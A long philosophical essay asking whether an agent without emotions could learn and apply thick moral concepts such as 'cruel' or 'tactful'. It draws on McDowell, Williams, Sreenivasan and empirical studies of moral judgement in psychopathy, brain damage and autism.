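All of this assumes that the agent is already aware of the relevant facts, but in ordinary life people have to notice them first. *From Appropriate Emotions to Values* (1998) describes a well-known account that gives emotion a central role in how we come to know values, rather than in what values are. On such an account, people detect cruelty through their feelings, even if cruelty itself does not depend on anyone's feelings.

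In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell describes a person who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted. Several facts about the evening could have moved him, including how much he would have enjoyed the party. His choice depends on which fact he sees as salient. McDowell thinks that for a virtuous person, the friend's trouble "silences" the party's appeal rather than outweighing it, so the party no longer seems to be a reason at all. He also thinks nobody could rank concerns in advance in a way that settles which fact should be salient on every occasion.

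He does not say that an emotion makes the friend's trouble salient. He considers the suggestion that we see situations in this way only because we can be brought to care about certain things, and so because of our emotional make-up. But he treats it as an opponent's reason for denying that such perceptions are knowledge, and he disputes only the denial.

Margaret Little, Martha Nussbaum and Michael Stocker give emotion a larger role, holding that it makes morally relevant features stand out. For example, an uncle at a family dinner jokes about his niece's failed exam. She laughs with everyone else, but her brother, who is fond of her, notices that she has stopped eating. A guest across the table can see her plate just as well but notices nothing. If someone later asks the guest whether the joke was cruel, he will say it wasn't, because she laughed.

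This is very likely true of human beings, because people can attend to only a few things at a time and attend more readily to what they care about. But we can't infer what any possible learner would need from how people usually notice cruelty. Stocker himself, in a passage that Koons quotes, says that successful scam artists and interrogators can have evaluative knowledge "without having the relevant emotions". A swindler can also notice that a widow has stopped eating, though he has a different reason for watching her.

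To extend the claim from humans to all learners, one would have to show that only emotion could select which features of a situation to consider. If a situation has just forty features that might matter, they can be combined in more than a trillion ways, and real situations have far more than forty. No agent could consider every combination before deciding whether a joke was cruel, so a purely cognitive agent would need some way to tell which features are worth considering. This is a good argument against a learner that takes in everything and weighs it all equally.

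This argument for emotion is weaker, since other things can direct a search. Software can mark a suspicious shadow on an X-ray, and nobody thinks it fears for the patient. One could object that it finds the right shadows only because doctors, who do care about patients, labelled thousands of earlier images. That is a reason to think that somebody's concern is needed somewhere, but not that whoever applies the concept has to feel it.

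One could also define an emotion as whatever makes some features stand out more than others. Then any agent that could handle the dinner would have emotions by definition, and so would the software. The claim that moral concepts require emotion would be true, but it would no longer be about pity, indignation or anything else people feel.

Emotion is also an unreliable guide. McDowell says that selfish fantasy distorts our vision and, following Aristotle, that desire can cloud what a person sees. The brother's affection helps him notice his sister's vulnerability, but it might also lead him to see an insult in a harmless remark. Anyone who uses feelings to recognize cruelty needs some way to tell when they have misled her. If she checks them against reasons, an agent without feelings could use the same reasons, though it might be slower to notice the relevant facts.

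Nussbaum makes a stronger claim that these replies do not address. She thinks an emotional response can be part of perceiving a situation fully, not just a means of doing so. On her view, someone who registers that a friend has died but feels no grief has not fully seen what has happened. This is partly right, but the person without grief can still apply "dead" and "bereaved" correctly, arrange the funeral, and know that joking about the death with the widow would be cruel. The emotional response she lacks may be very important to being a good friend but unnecessary for using the words.

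McDowell himself separates these abilities when he describes kindness. He says a kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, but she need not think of what she does as kind, or even have the concept. She may just think of it as the thing to do. Someone else, perhaps a more articulate observer with more interest in theory, can sort her actions into the kind, the fair and the brave. McDowell presumably imagines this observer as a human with the usual feelings, but the only qualifications he mentions are being articulate and interested in theory.

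## Understanding a moral outlook without sharing it

An anthropologist can learn a community's moral words without adopting its morality. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams thinks an insightful observer can understand how people use a thick concept, and anticipate how they will apply it, without sharing their values. But she has to grasp in imagination what the concept is for. She cannot learn the word from entirely outside the community's concerns, as an odd way of sorting neutral facts.

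Williams argues, against views like Hare's, that how people apply a concept to new cases depends on the interest the concept represents. He finds it very plausible that some ethical concepts work this way, though he says his argument hardly needs more than the possibility. McDowell required an outsider to try to make sense of what the community admires, and Williams adds that she does this by imagination. He does not say what her imagination draws on. This matters for a purely cognitive agent, which could imagine a bridge falling down but has no experience of shame to draw on.

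### Reporting a concept and using it

Williams's observer can even join in the community's discussions of how to use a word, yet the concept may not really be hers. When the headman says that a boy is F, where F is a local concept, she will not say so in her own voice. Williams argues that she can still call the headman's statement true, and he compares her to a visitor at a school whose pupils call one of the buildings "Weeds", a name that only they may use. The visitor cannot properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but if a pupil says so, the visitor can say that the pupil's statement is true.

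The visitor, however, can refer to the building in another way. Williams admits that the observer has no independent word for the things that are F, only the phrase "what they call F". He thinks she shows that she understands the local word if she uses this phrase intelligently.

In *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge and Reflection*, the philosopher A. W. Moore prefers a comparison with time. Before 1969, people could truly say that nobody had walked on the moon. We can't truly say it now, but we understand what they meant and see that they knew it. Moore suggests that an observer may likewise mention a concept without using it, because she no longer has, or never had, the ethical point of view that goes with it.

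An agent without emotions might be in a similar position with "cruel". It might know that the neighbour's forged letters are what people call cruel without ever condemning them itself. But the comparison doesn't show that the agent could know this. Anyone who understands the sentence about the moon today could have used it in 1960, whereas the agent has never seen anything as deserving condemnation.

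### "Plonk" and "mangu"

In "Understanding Alien Morals" (2001), Gopal Sreenivasan invents a word, "plonk", that few observers would want to adopt. In a passage that Koons quotes, he describes a tribe whose fierce communal pride rests on a belief that the tribe is inherently superior. Calling things plonk partly expresses this pride, and the fact that some things are plonk is also a source of it. Part of the word's meaning is that if someone is plonk, his interests count for no more than an animal's.

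To master the word "plonk", an outsider has to know what part pride plays in its use, and what the tribe counts as an expression or a source of pride. Suppose the tribe calls a stranger plonk when he eats scraps from its fires, and another when he bows to its children, but not a stranger who offers a fair price for a horse. If she has noticed only that all three are strangers, she will be surprised that the horse buyer isn't called plonk. She can see why once she knows that these people take pride in being begged from and bowed to, and she can also guess that they will call a man plonk if he offers to carry their baggage for nothing.

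Sreenivasan's requirements all concern what the outsider must know. He does not say that she must feel the tribe's pride, and she could hardly feel it fully, because she does not believe the tribe is superior.

She can add the word to her own language as "plonk*", with the same meaning, but she will not think it true of anyone. She may hold that every sentence calling someone plonk* is false, because nobody's interests count for as little as the word implies. Or she may hold that these sentences are neither true nor false, because the word presupposes the tribe's superiority, just as "He has stopped cheating" is arguably neither true nor false of a man who never cheated. Koons uses the example of the tribe's word against an argument, based on Donald Davidson's work on translation, that we can understand people only if we take most of their beliefs to be true.

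The example also makes it harder to say what it means to follow a concept. If nobody is plonk, a parrot that never said "plonk" would never misapply the word. The outsider differs from the parrot because she can tell which strangers the tribe will call plonk. For a word like this, the main skill we can test is predicting what insiders will say. With "cruel", we can also test whether a learner recognizes acts that really are cruel.

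Koons takes a real example from the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, whose 1937 book on the Azande, a people of central Africa, explains their word "mangu". In one sense, mangu is a material substance in the bodies of certain people. The Azande find it in the dead by autopsy, and oracles supposedly diagnose it in the living. In another, it is a supposed psychic emanation from this substance that people believe can injure health and property. English has no equivalent word, but an English reader can understand "mangu" from the definition. Words like "supposed" let Evans-Pritchard explain the idea without endorsing it.

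Williams says that magic is at least partly an idea about causes. A speaker can therefore make every check the local rules require and still say something false, if nothing of the kind he describes has harmed anyone. "Plonk" may fail in a similar way because it depends on a belief about the tribe's superiority. But Williams does not think that every local moral word commits its users to a claim that an observer must reject. When a word does not, the observer may accept that what its users say is true and still decline to say it herself.

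A purely cognitive agent could learn "mangu" from this definition almost as well as a human reader could, since it would only need to know what an autopsy finds and what the oracles say. That supports Koons's claim that people can understand words that have no single-word equivalent in their own language. But the example shows little about emotion, because the definition describes mangu without evaluating it. A similar definition of "plonk" might be "a stranger whose conduct flatters the tribe's pride, and whose interests the tribe therefore disregards". The agent could learn this definition too, but it would have to work out what will flatter the tribe's pride in order to use it.

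### Three analyses of "tactful"

How much an outsider needs to know about insiders' evaluations depends on how a word combines evaluation with description. Roberts compares three analyses of "tactful", all of which divide it into a thin evaluation and a non-evaluative part. The simplest is close to Hare's view:

*An act is tactful if and only if it is T, and it is good because it is T.*

Here T is a fixed set of non-evaluative qualities. Hare requires evaluations to be consistent, so if one act is good because it is T, every T act is good. T and "tactful" therefore apply to exactly the same acts, and an outsider who can recognize T can tell which acts are tactful without asking whether they are good.

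For example, she might first suppose that T is keeping quiet about something that would hurt a person's feelings. She would correctly count a guest who doesn't mention the burnt pie as tactful. She would also wrongly count a colleague who lets a speaker walk on stage in torn trousers. On this analysis, her mistake shows only that she hasn't found the right T. She can add that the silence must not lead to greater embarrassment later. With enough corrections, she could identify tactful acts from their non-evaluative features alone.

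Someone can keep this formula but deny that being T always makes an act good. Whether it does then depends on context in a way that no manageable set of principles can capture. Roberts explains that the analysis has to rule out such principles because anyone who could write them down could add them to T and get a longer non-evaluative description that again fitted exactly the tactful acts. Without such principles, the outsider can recognize T but cannot tell from non-evaluative features which T acts are good because of it. She has to judge this herself or find out how the insiders would judge it.

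Blackburn gives an example of roughly this form, in which people call others "fat" with a sneer but make an exception for Pavarotti. On his view, their tone expresses contempt. The contempt isn't part of what "fat" means, but it helps determine whom they call fat in that tone. An outsider who learned to exempt great singers might therefore wrongly exempt a tenor whom these speakers find pompous.

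It is uncertain whether such exceptions ever end. Blomberg, in *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, reports that in 1998 Blackburn thought the sneered "fat" had a descriptive pattern, as "cruel" and "courageous" did. The only concepts he explicitly said had none were "funny", "divine" and "gross". If he was right about "fat", a patient outsider could add exceptions to her description and so learn whom the sneerers will leave out, as she could with Hare's version of "tactful".

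Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, offer analyses that leave part of the description for evaluation to fill in. Roberts adapts their approach to "tactful":

*An act is tactful if and only if it is good, and it has certain properties of sort T that make anything that has them good.*

In this formula, T is only a general sort of property, such as those concerning other people's feelings. An insider finds the important properties of that sort by judging what is good, but because they are the same in every case, an outsider could in principle find them by elimination. Suppose there are thirty properties of sort T, and an act is tactful if and only if it has a particular three of them. There are 4,060 possible sets of three. If the insiders point out a tactful act that has ten of the thirty properties, only 120 sets remain. A second tactful act that has only five of those ten leaves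 10 sets, and a third that has only three of those five leaves one.

On this analysis, an outsider does not strictly need to make or imagine any evaluation, but in practice she very probably would, because nobody gives her a list of thirty relevant properties. The property that matters might be one she would never think to list, such as whether the other person has already guessed the bad news.

Elstein and Hurka also propose a form of analysis with a second evaluation inside the description. For example, an act might be courageous if it is good because someone risks harm for something worth more than the harm. An outsider sees a warrior run back through arrows to fetch a flag. To predict whether his people will call this courageous, she has to know what the flag is worth to them, but she need not value it herself. She might learn its worth to them by seeing them bury a torn flag with the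 honours they give to a dead man, which an agent that valued nothing could also notice.

When an outsider does need the insiders' evaluation, then, she may only need to predict it. A man who has been sneered at for being fat since he was at school may be better than anyone at predicting who will be sneered at next. He doesn't share the contempt, though he may have learned to watch for it because it hurts him. The people whom Sreenivasan's tribe calls plonk would have at least as good a reason to learn the tribe's habits.

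### What imagination draws on

The man who predicts the sneer has presumably felt contempt himself, and he may be using that experience. Philosophers of mind distinguish two ways of predicting another person's reactions. In simulation, an observer uses her own mind as a model. She pretends to have the other person's beliefs and desires, lets her own feelings respond to the imagined situation, and expects him to respond the same way. She can instead use a theory, a set of generalizations about what causes which reactions, as a beekeeper does when he predicts that a hive will swarm.

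Williams requires the observer to grasp a concept's point "imaginatively", which suggests simulation, though he does not use the term. A visitor to the tribe may never have thought herself superior to anyone, but she has been proud of her sister, and of her town when its team won a cup. She can draw on that pride to imagine a much stronger one, supported by a belief in the tribe's superiority that she does not share, and how it would feel to be bowed to. A purely cognitive agent can suppose for the sake of argument that the tribe is superior and work out what follows, but it has no pride of its own to draw on.

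Simulation would also help with Blomberg's doubt about how grasping the point of an evaluation differs from accepting it. The visitor can feel a little of the tribe's pride while imagining she is a member, then stop and remember that she thinks the tribe is no better than its neighbours. If this were the only way to grasp an evaluation without accepting it, the agent could not grasp one that way.

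But the visitor's feelings can also mislead her. Suppose strangers begin to sing the tribe's songs. When a nearby town copied her own town's festival, she was flattered at first and later felt robbed, so if she imagines herself as one of the tribe, she may expect its members to be either delighted or furious. To decide which is more likely, she needs to know something about them, such as that they teach the songs only to their own initiated sons. That fact would be just as useful to an agent that had never felt proud or robbed.

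Simulation is likely to be least reliable for people who are least like the observer. *Thick description, fat syntax, and alternative conceptual systems* (1997) argues that describing people very unlike ourselves in terms of what they believe and want is problematic, but that anthropologists can and do describe such people's states of mind well, in terms similar to those of some cognitive psychology. If that is right, an observer may understand the most foreign outlooks better through a theory than by imagining herself into them.

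### Whether a theory would serve as well

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought an account of a people's way of life could fail in two opposite ways. In a passage that Moore quotes, he compares them to "an ethnography of witchcraft as written by a witch" and one "written by a geometer". The witch cannot see beyond her people's own ideas, and the geometer misses what is distinctive about their lives. A purely cognitive agent need not ignore people's fears, hopes and pride just because it has none of its own, even though it sounds like the geometer.

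*Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism* (Bergqvist 2018) quotes a later essay by Williams on how to explain the way the world guides people's use of thick concepts. He thinks the explanation must mention psychological facts as well as physical and perceptible qualities, and that a vital part of it will lie in the desires, attitudes and needs that people acquire by growing up in different social worlds. An agent without emotions could study all of these, so Williams's view gives such a theorist some encouragement. But explaining a practice is easier than predicting it. A historian might explain why a tribe came to despise strangers who bow and still be unable to predict what it will say about those who sing.

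The philosopher Scanlon raises a doubt about Williams's claim that the world guides the use of thick concepts. If people must be guided by an evaluative perspective to apply these concepts, it is less clear that the world is guiding them. One answer is that the perspective determines which facts matter, and those facts then determine whether the concept applies. Once we know that the tribe prides itself on being bowed to, whether a stranger bowed is an ordinary question of fact. If this answer is right, the agent would have to know the perspective and the facts but would not have to adopt the perspective.

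A learner may also know which acts a moral term covers without understanding why they count as good. Ramírez Calle (2011), in *Between Non-Cognitivism and Realism in Ethics*, imagines such an apprentice and compares him to a child who sticks red labels on all square things because somebody told him to. On her account, people judge that a type of behaviour serves a moral function, such as protecting everyone's needs and interests equally, and they evaluate it for that reason. From then on, they need only recognize the type.

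The apprentice has learned only to recognize the behaviour. If people changed their evaluation because the behaviour no longer served its function, he would go on labelling it as before. He would also have no basis for labelling a type of behaviour that nobody had judged yet. An agent that knew the function could do better in both cases, and it could see whether a practice protected people's interests without caring about those interests.

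A theory of the tribe's emotions faces a more serious difficulty. The theory might be that people are proud of things they think good and regard as their own. That is probably roughly true, but it predicts very little until we know what the tribe thinks good. If those things have no non-evaluative pattern, the agent has only replaced the problem of predicting "plonk" with that of predicting pride. Bergqvist describes a view, common among philosophers who write about thick concepts, that nobody can determine what such a concept applies to without using it. If "using" it means applying it in one's own voice, Williams's observer is a counterexample, because she can anticipate how others will use a concept that is not hers. But if it only means thinking about cases as an insider would, she may be doing that, with the help of her own feelings.

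Simulation has an advantage here because the human observer doesn't have to state any pattern. If her pride is enough like the tribe's, she can imagine a new case and see how she responds, much as an engineer can test a model wing in a wind tunnel without solving the airflow equations.

But the agent might be able to build its own model. Blomberg reports an argument by Dancy about connectionist models, which are networks of simple linked units that learn from examples without needing explicit rules. Dancy thinks these models, together with theories on which people learn from typical cases, show that it is at least possible to master a concept whose instances share no non-evaluative pattern. The agent might train such a network on thousands of the tribe's reactions and then consult it about the singers, even if nobody could say in general what the tribe is proud of.

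A model good enough to replace pride need not itself be pride. It only has to connect situations with the tribe's verdicts. It doesn't have to make the agent boast, resent an insult or refuse help, just as the model wing doesn't have to carry passengers. A functionalist might count the model as pride if it did everything that pride does.

Dancy's argument shows at most that such learning is possible. A network might need far more examples than a human visitor, who already has years of experience of her own pride and other people's. It might also fail with the singers if their case is unlike anything in its training. The success of anthropologists cannot show how much simulation contributes, because they can draw on their own feelings as well as their observations. A better test would be whether someone who lacks an emotion, or feels very little of it, can predict the judgements of people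 who feel it strongly.

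## What people with reduced emotional response can judge

Robert Harris shot and killed two teenage boys in California in 1978. The philosopher Gary Watson described him in a 1987 essay, and Koons cites him as a man who knew that what he was doing was wrong but did not care. If that is true, someone can understand a moral concept without sharing the concern behind it.

One case can refute a claim about everyone if it is described correctly, but it is hard to say what Harris lacked. Koons calls him a "thrill killer", which implies that he felt something. He also grew up among people with ordinary emotions, and may have had more of them himself when he learned words like "mean" and "unfair". Someone who goes blind at thirty still knows what red looks like, and Harris could similarly have kept concepts he could not have acquired as an adult.

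It is also hard to say which moral judgements Harris could make. Knowing that it is wrong to shoot two boys is about the easiest one, and an agent that had memorized a dozen forbidden acts could make it. We would learn more by asking him about the letters the neighbour forged, and then about the ones the pitying friend forged.

Koons takes two more examples from clinical writers whom Michael Stocker cites. The psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg wrote that some people with obsessive personalities understand the emotional depth of others surprisingly well while seeming cold themselves. The psychologist David Shapiro described a psychopath who manipulated a prison psychologist by noticing just the things about him that were useful. A man who can tell that a psychologist wants to be trusted has a skill that applying a word like "cruel" often requires, since cruelty depends so much on what people want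 and feel. But to apply the word, he would still need to know which wants and feelings count.

### Rules that a teacher could change

Researchers have tried to go beyond single cases by testing groups of people with psychopathy, a pattern of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Clinicians often assess it from interviews and records, using a checklist devised by the psychologist Robert Hare. The checklist covers impulsive and criminal behaviour as well as shallow feelings, so two people with the same score may differ a lot in how much they feel.

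In 1995, James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that people taking the test judge whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher permits it, but that pulling someone's hair is not, whatever the teacher says. Blair gave the test to people in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having psychopathic disorder. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that they struggled to draw the distinction.

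The psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to mistake conventional rules for moral ones, saying that none of the acts would be acceptable, no matter who permitted them. If they had seen nothing wrong with hurting people except that rules forbid it, they would presumably have said that pulling hair is fine once the teacher allows it.

Blair's result has two main explanations. One is that people who do not feel for victims fail to see that suffering is a reason against an act whatever the authorities say, and so have no basis for putting hair-pulling in a separate category. The other is that the patients wanted to seem reformed, since a man who hopes for release may think it safest to condemn everything. Defenders of the first explanation can reply that if he understood the distinction, he could have made a better impression by drawing it, as most people do. But he might have doubted that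 a psychologist would be impressed to hear him say that some rules do not matter much.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a forced choice between moral and conventional wrongs. Suppose participants know that a list contains eight of each. A man can no longer make himself look good by calling all sixteen moral, so if he can tell the two kinds apart, he has good reason to show it. If he can't and chooses eight at random, he will find about four of the moral wrongs.

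The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. IQ and some components of psychopathy did, so a narrower deficit is still possible. But the result makes it much less likely that psychopaths in general cannot draw the distinction. The larger sample is another reason to give this result more weight than Blair's.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raises two further doubts about the earlier evidence. First, researchers had given adults stories written for children. Second, the adults judged most acts forbidden, while young people with psychopathic traits judged most permissible. It is not clear why a lack of feeling would make adults too strict and teenagers too lenient.

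Even a perfect version of this test would check only part of what following a moral concept requires. Someone might know that cruelty is wrong whatever a teacher says and yet see nothing cruel in the letters. Another person might apply "cruel" as well as anyone but hold the strange view that a king can make cruelty permissible.

### Trolleys, prisoners and students

Cima and her colleagues instead gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre and, for comparison, to 23 other offenders and 35 men from the general population. The men said whether they would harm someone, usually to prevent a greater harm. In the seven "impersonal" dilemmas, the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the fourteen "personal" ones, someone caused the harm with his own hands, such as by pushing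 a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups on either kind. On a questionnaire that asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal, the psychopathic men also scored about the same as the others. Cima and colleagues had some independent evidence that these men reacted less strongly. Under stress, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic men. This is evidence of a weak reaction to stress, but someone who stays calm in front of an audience may still feel pity for others.

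The title of their paper makes a stronger claim than a group of 14 men can support. Each man's answer to a dilemma changes the group's result by about seven percentage points. On four of the eleven personal dilemmas in which the harm would help other people, the psychopathic men said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the others. The researchers reasonably treat this as chance variation, but with so few men, a real difference could also go undetected.

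Another problem is that Cima and colleagues asked "Would you?", which is a question about what a man would do, but described the answers as judgements. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked students both what they would do and what was acceptable. Psychopathic traits were linked only to the answers about what they would do. If the same is true of prisoners, a psychopathic prisoner who says he would push the man off the bridge may still agree with other people about whether he ought to.

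Small studies have given conflicting results, so pooled data are more useful. In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016) combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral answers was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in answers (0.14 squared). If we split people into a more and a less psychopathic half, about 54 per cent of the more psychopathic half would give more unusual answers than the typical participant, compared with 46 per cent of the less psychopathic half.

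Even this estimate may be too high. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Results also varied widely across studies, so we can't infer much from the average about any one kind of test.

The meaning of the average is uncertain too. Marshall and colleagues treated willingness to harm one person to save several as a sign of a moral deficit. But many moral philosophers would accept this in at least some of the dilemmas, and they presumably have the concept of wrongness. The other tests in the analysis were based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In a typical one, people decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank the reasons that bear on the decision. They score higher for appealing to human rights than to self-interest, whatever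 they decide. The correlation between psychopathy and poor results on these tests was only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

Most of the people in the analysis were also not psychopaths. Only 413 of the 4,376 (about nine per cent) came from forensic or psychiatric samples. The rest were students and members of the public, most of whom had described their own personalities in a questionnaire. We can learn very little about an agent that feels nothing from a student who scores a little higher than his classmates on callousness. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between types of sample, but they warn that such comparisons had little statistical power.

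Some researchers conclude that psychopathic people may understand morality better than the public and many professionals assume. A 2020 review by Rasmus Larsen and two colleagues found no consistent, well-replicated evidence that psychopaths' moral judgement is impaired at all. Some psychologists respond that ordinary moral dilemmas are too crude a test to detect the impairment.

Someone who will not push the man off the bridge may be obeying a rule against killing, or may be reluctant to do anything. The CNI model separates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers who use it vary each dilemma so that a norm sometimes forbids the act and sometimes requires it, and the benefits sometimes exceed the costs and sometimes don't. Suppose a woman performs forbidden acts 50 per cent of the time when they do more good than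 harm, and 20 per cent of the time when they do more harm than good. Her C is the difference, 0.3. When a norm requires acts that do more harm than good, she performs them 55 per cent of the time, 35 points more often than when a norm forbids them. In the model, norms affect only the 70 per cent of her answers that consequences have not settled, so her N is 0.35 ÷ 0.7 = 0.5.

In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, psychologists used this model to compare 443 people on four facets of psychopathy. Studies with the model have generally found that people with stronger psychopathic traits give less weight to moral norms. But someone may give norms little weight because he does not know them, or because he knows them and does not accept them. Only the first would show that he cannot grasp moral concepts.

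In a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers tested whether people high in psychopathy misunderstand society's norms or understand but reject them. They asked some participants whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy misunderstand the norms, they should differ from other people just as much on the second question as on the first, but if they only reject the norms, the difference should disappear when they answer for society. The results suggested a mix of misunderstanding and rejection. The participants high in psychopathy, who were online workers in the United States, may therefore have been somewhat worse at predicting other people's verdicts, which is the ability McDowell asked about.

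### Accidents

Most of these tests concern how people weigh one harm against another. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) tested something closer to the case of the letters. They gave 20 psychopathic prisoners and 25 others short stories that varied a person's intention and the outcome independently. The two groups judged intended harms and failed attempts to harm someone similarly, but the psychopathic prisoners thought accidental harms were more permissible than the others did.

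Young and colleagues suggest that the psychopathic prisoners failed to appreciate what the victims had suffered. That may be right, but it does not follow that the prisoners gave the wrong answers. If a man serves his guest a cake without knowing that it contains nuts, and she becomes very ill, the people who condemn him are arguably mistaken. Their sympathy for the guest may have led them to blame someone who did nothing wrong.

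The answers about failed attempts give more support to the view that a purely cognitive agent could follow the use of "cruel". To judge a failed attempt correctly, a person must condemn it even though nobody was harmed, and to judge the letters, he must also see the bad motive behind a harmless result. The psychopathic prisoners could evidently do this in simple cases. Some evidence suggests, however, that psychopathic traits affect judgements about frightening people more than judgements about physically hurting them. If so, people with these traits might have the most difficulty judging cruelty that causes no physical injury.

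### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries can reduce emotion in people who previously had the usual amount. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, is important for normal emotions, especially social ones such as guilt and embarrassment. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. They compared these patients with people who had no brain damage and with patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain, according to Scientific American's *When Morality Is Hard to Like*.

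The patients gave ordinary answers to most of the questions, but they were more willing than other people to approve of doing something terrible with one's own hands for the sake of a greater good. In one such dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a noise. A baby begins to cry, and someone must decide whether to smother it. The patients were not indifferent to harm in general, since they still objected when someone would harm others only for his own benefit.

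Emotion may normally prevent people from accepting these harms, and other measurements fit this explanation. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with stronger skin responses to such dilemmas, a sign of emotional arousal, are less likely to endorse the harm, and that patients with this damage show no such response before endorsing it. It concludes that emotions appear to cause at least some moral judgements. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. These patients were more aroused than other people and less willing to harm one person to save several.

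This is fairly good evidence that emotion influences verdicts in hard dilemmas, but it does not show that the patients with less emotion judged them wrongly. Moral philosophers have argued about the footbridge dilemma for decades, and nobody can call an answer correct or incorrect without taking a side. The patients also had no difficulty with the many cases on which people agree.

Another finding is more troubling for an agent without emotions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect the intentions behind them. They judge both accidents and failed attempts abnormally. A patient who did this with the letters might give the unusual answer that the neighbour is being kind because the letters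 make the old man happy, which would clearly be a mistake.

This mistake may have a cause other than a lack of feeling, though. The review also suggests that these patients have trouble considering anything removed from what they currently perceive, such as other people's intentions. If the patient cannot keep the neighbour's motive in mind, he will misjudge the letters however much he feels. A purely cognitive agent would not have this difficulty. Reduced emotion also does not always lead people to ignore intentions. The psychopathic prisoners, who probably also felt less than most people, considered intentions when they judged failed attempts.

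### Autism and empathy

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people show that moral agency does not require empathy. Many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling, but Kennett pointed out that many also have a strong sense of duty, try to treat people fairly and are upset to learn that they have hurt someone. Psychopaths are often good at reading other people but indifferent to how they ought to treat them. She concluded that a concern to act on reasons, which she connected with Kant, matters more to moral agency than empathy.

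Suppose an autistic woman is at the family dinner where the uncle jokes about his niece's failed exam. She may not notice that the niece has stopped eating, or may not see what it means. But if someone explains, she may judge at once that the joke was cruel and resolve never to make one like it. Her difficulty is in finding out that the niece is upset. If she can apply the word "cruel" correctly once she knows this, she does not need to have detected the niece's distress by sharing it.

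The example gives Koons some support because it suggests that people can follow moral concepts in different ways. But it is poor evidence about an agent with no emotions. Wanting to be fair and being upset at having hurt someone are emotional attitudes, and often strong ones. Having difficulty reading other people's feelings is also different from not caring about them. Kennett's argument therefore counts against the view that moral concepts require one particular emotional capacity, but it doesn't rule out the view that they require an agent to care about something.

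Autism is also distinct from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings, which only some autistic people have. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia, through weaker concern for the victim, to greater willingness to sacrifice one person to save several. People with alexithymia may still have many feelings they cannot name, so their answers are no better guide to what an emotionless agent would say.

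### Whether emotion causes moral judgements or is part of them

Philosophers who give emotion a central role in moral judgement may think that emotions cause our verdicts, so that a person feels indignant about the letters and therefore concludes that they are cruel. Or they may think that emotions are part of the verdict, so that someone with no tendency to feel indignant is not really judging the letters cruel, even if he says they are cruel.

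Shaun Nichols thinks that moral judgement depends on knowledge of rules together with feelings about other people's suffering. The feelings explain why a rule against hitting seems to hold whatever a teacher says, while a rule against talking does not. Blair's study fits this theory well, because people with weak feelings for victims knew the rules but failed to tell the two kinds apart. The forced-choice result fits it less well. Nichols could answer that the offenders had learned from other people which rules are serious. That is plausible, but it would mean that learning can explain at least some of what he attributes to feeling.

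Jesse Prinz holds that emotions are part of moral judgements. He can say that a psychopath who calls theft wrong means only that other people forbid it. The studies cannot refute this, because they record only people's answers. But like non-cognitivism, Prinz's view is mainly about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it does not imply that the psychopath will misjudge new cases.

Evidence from experiments on people with ordinary emotions seems more direct, but it is contested. Researchers have hypnotized people to feel disgust at a neutral word, for example, and found that they condemned acts more severely when the description contained that word. Later attempts to repeat some of the best-known results have failed or found other explanations. Even if the hypnosis worked as reported, it would show emotion distorting people's judgment, since the wording of a description does not make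 an act worse.

Critics of the emotional theories also point out that, in ordinary life, people can judge an act wrong without feeling anything. People reliably feel something when a wrong affects them or someone they value. But a reader who learns that a merchant cheated his brother two hundred years ago may judge that the merchant acted badly and feel no anger. Prinz can reply that the reader is disposed to be angry and would be if she thought about the brother for longer. This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because a person can have a disposition that never shows itself.

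Cima and colleagues suggest that emotion may follow a moral judgement, or may only make it more or less severe. On the second account, the patients with prefrontal damage still think smothering the baby is bad, but less bad than other people do, so the villagers' lives outweigh it more easily.

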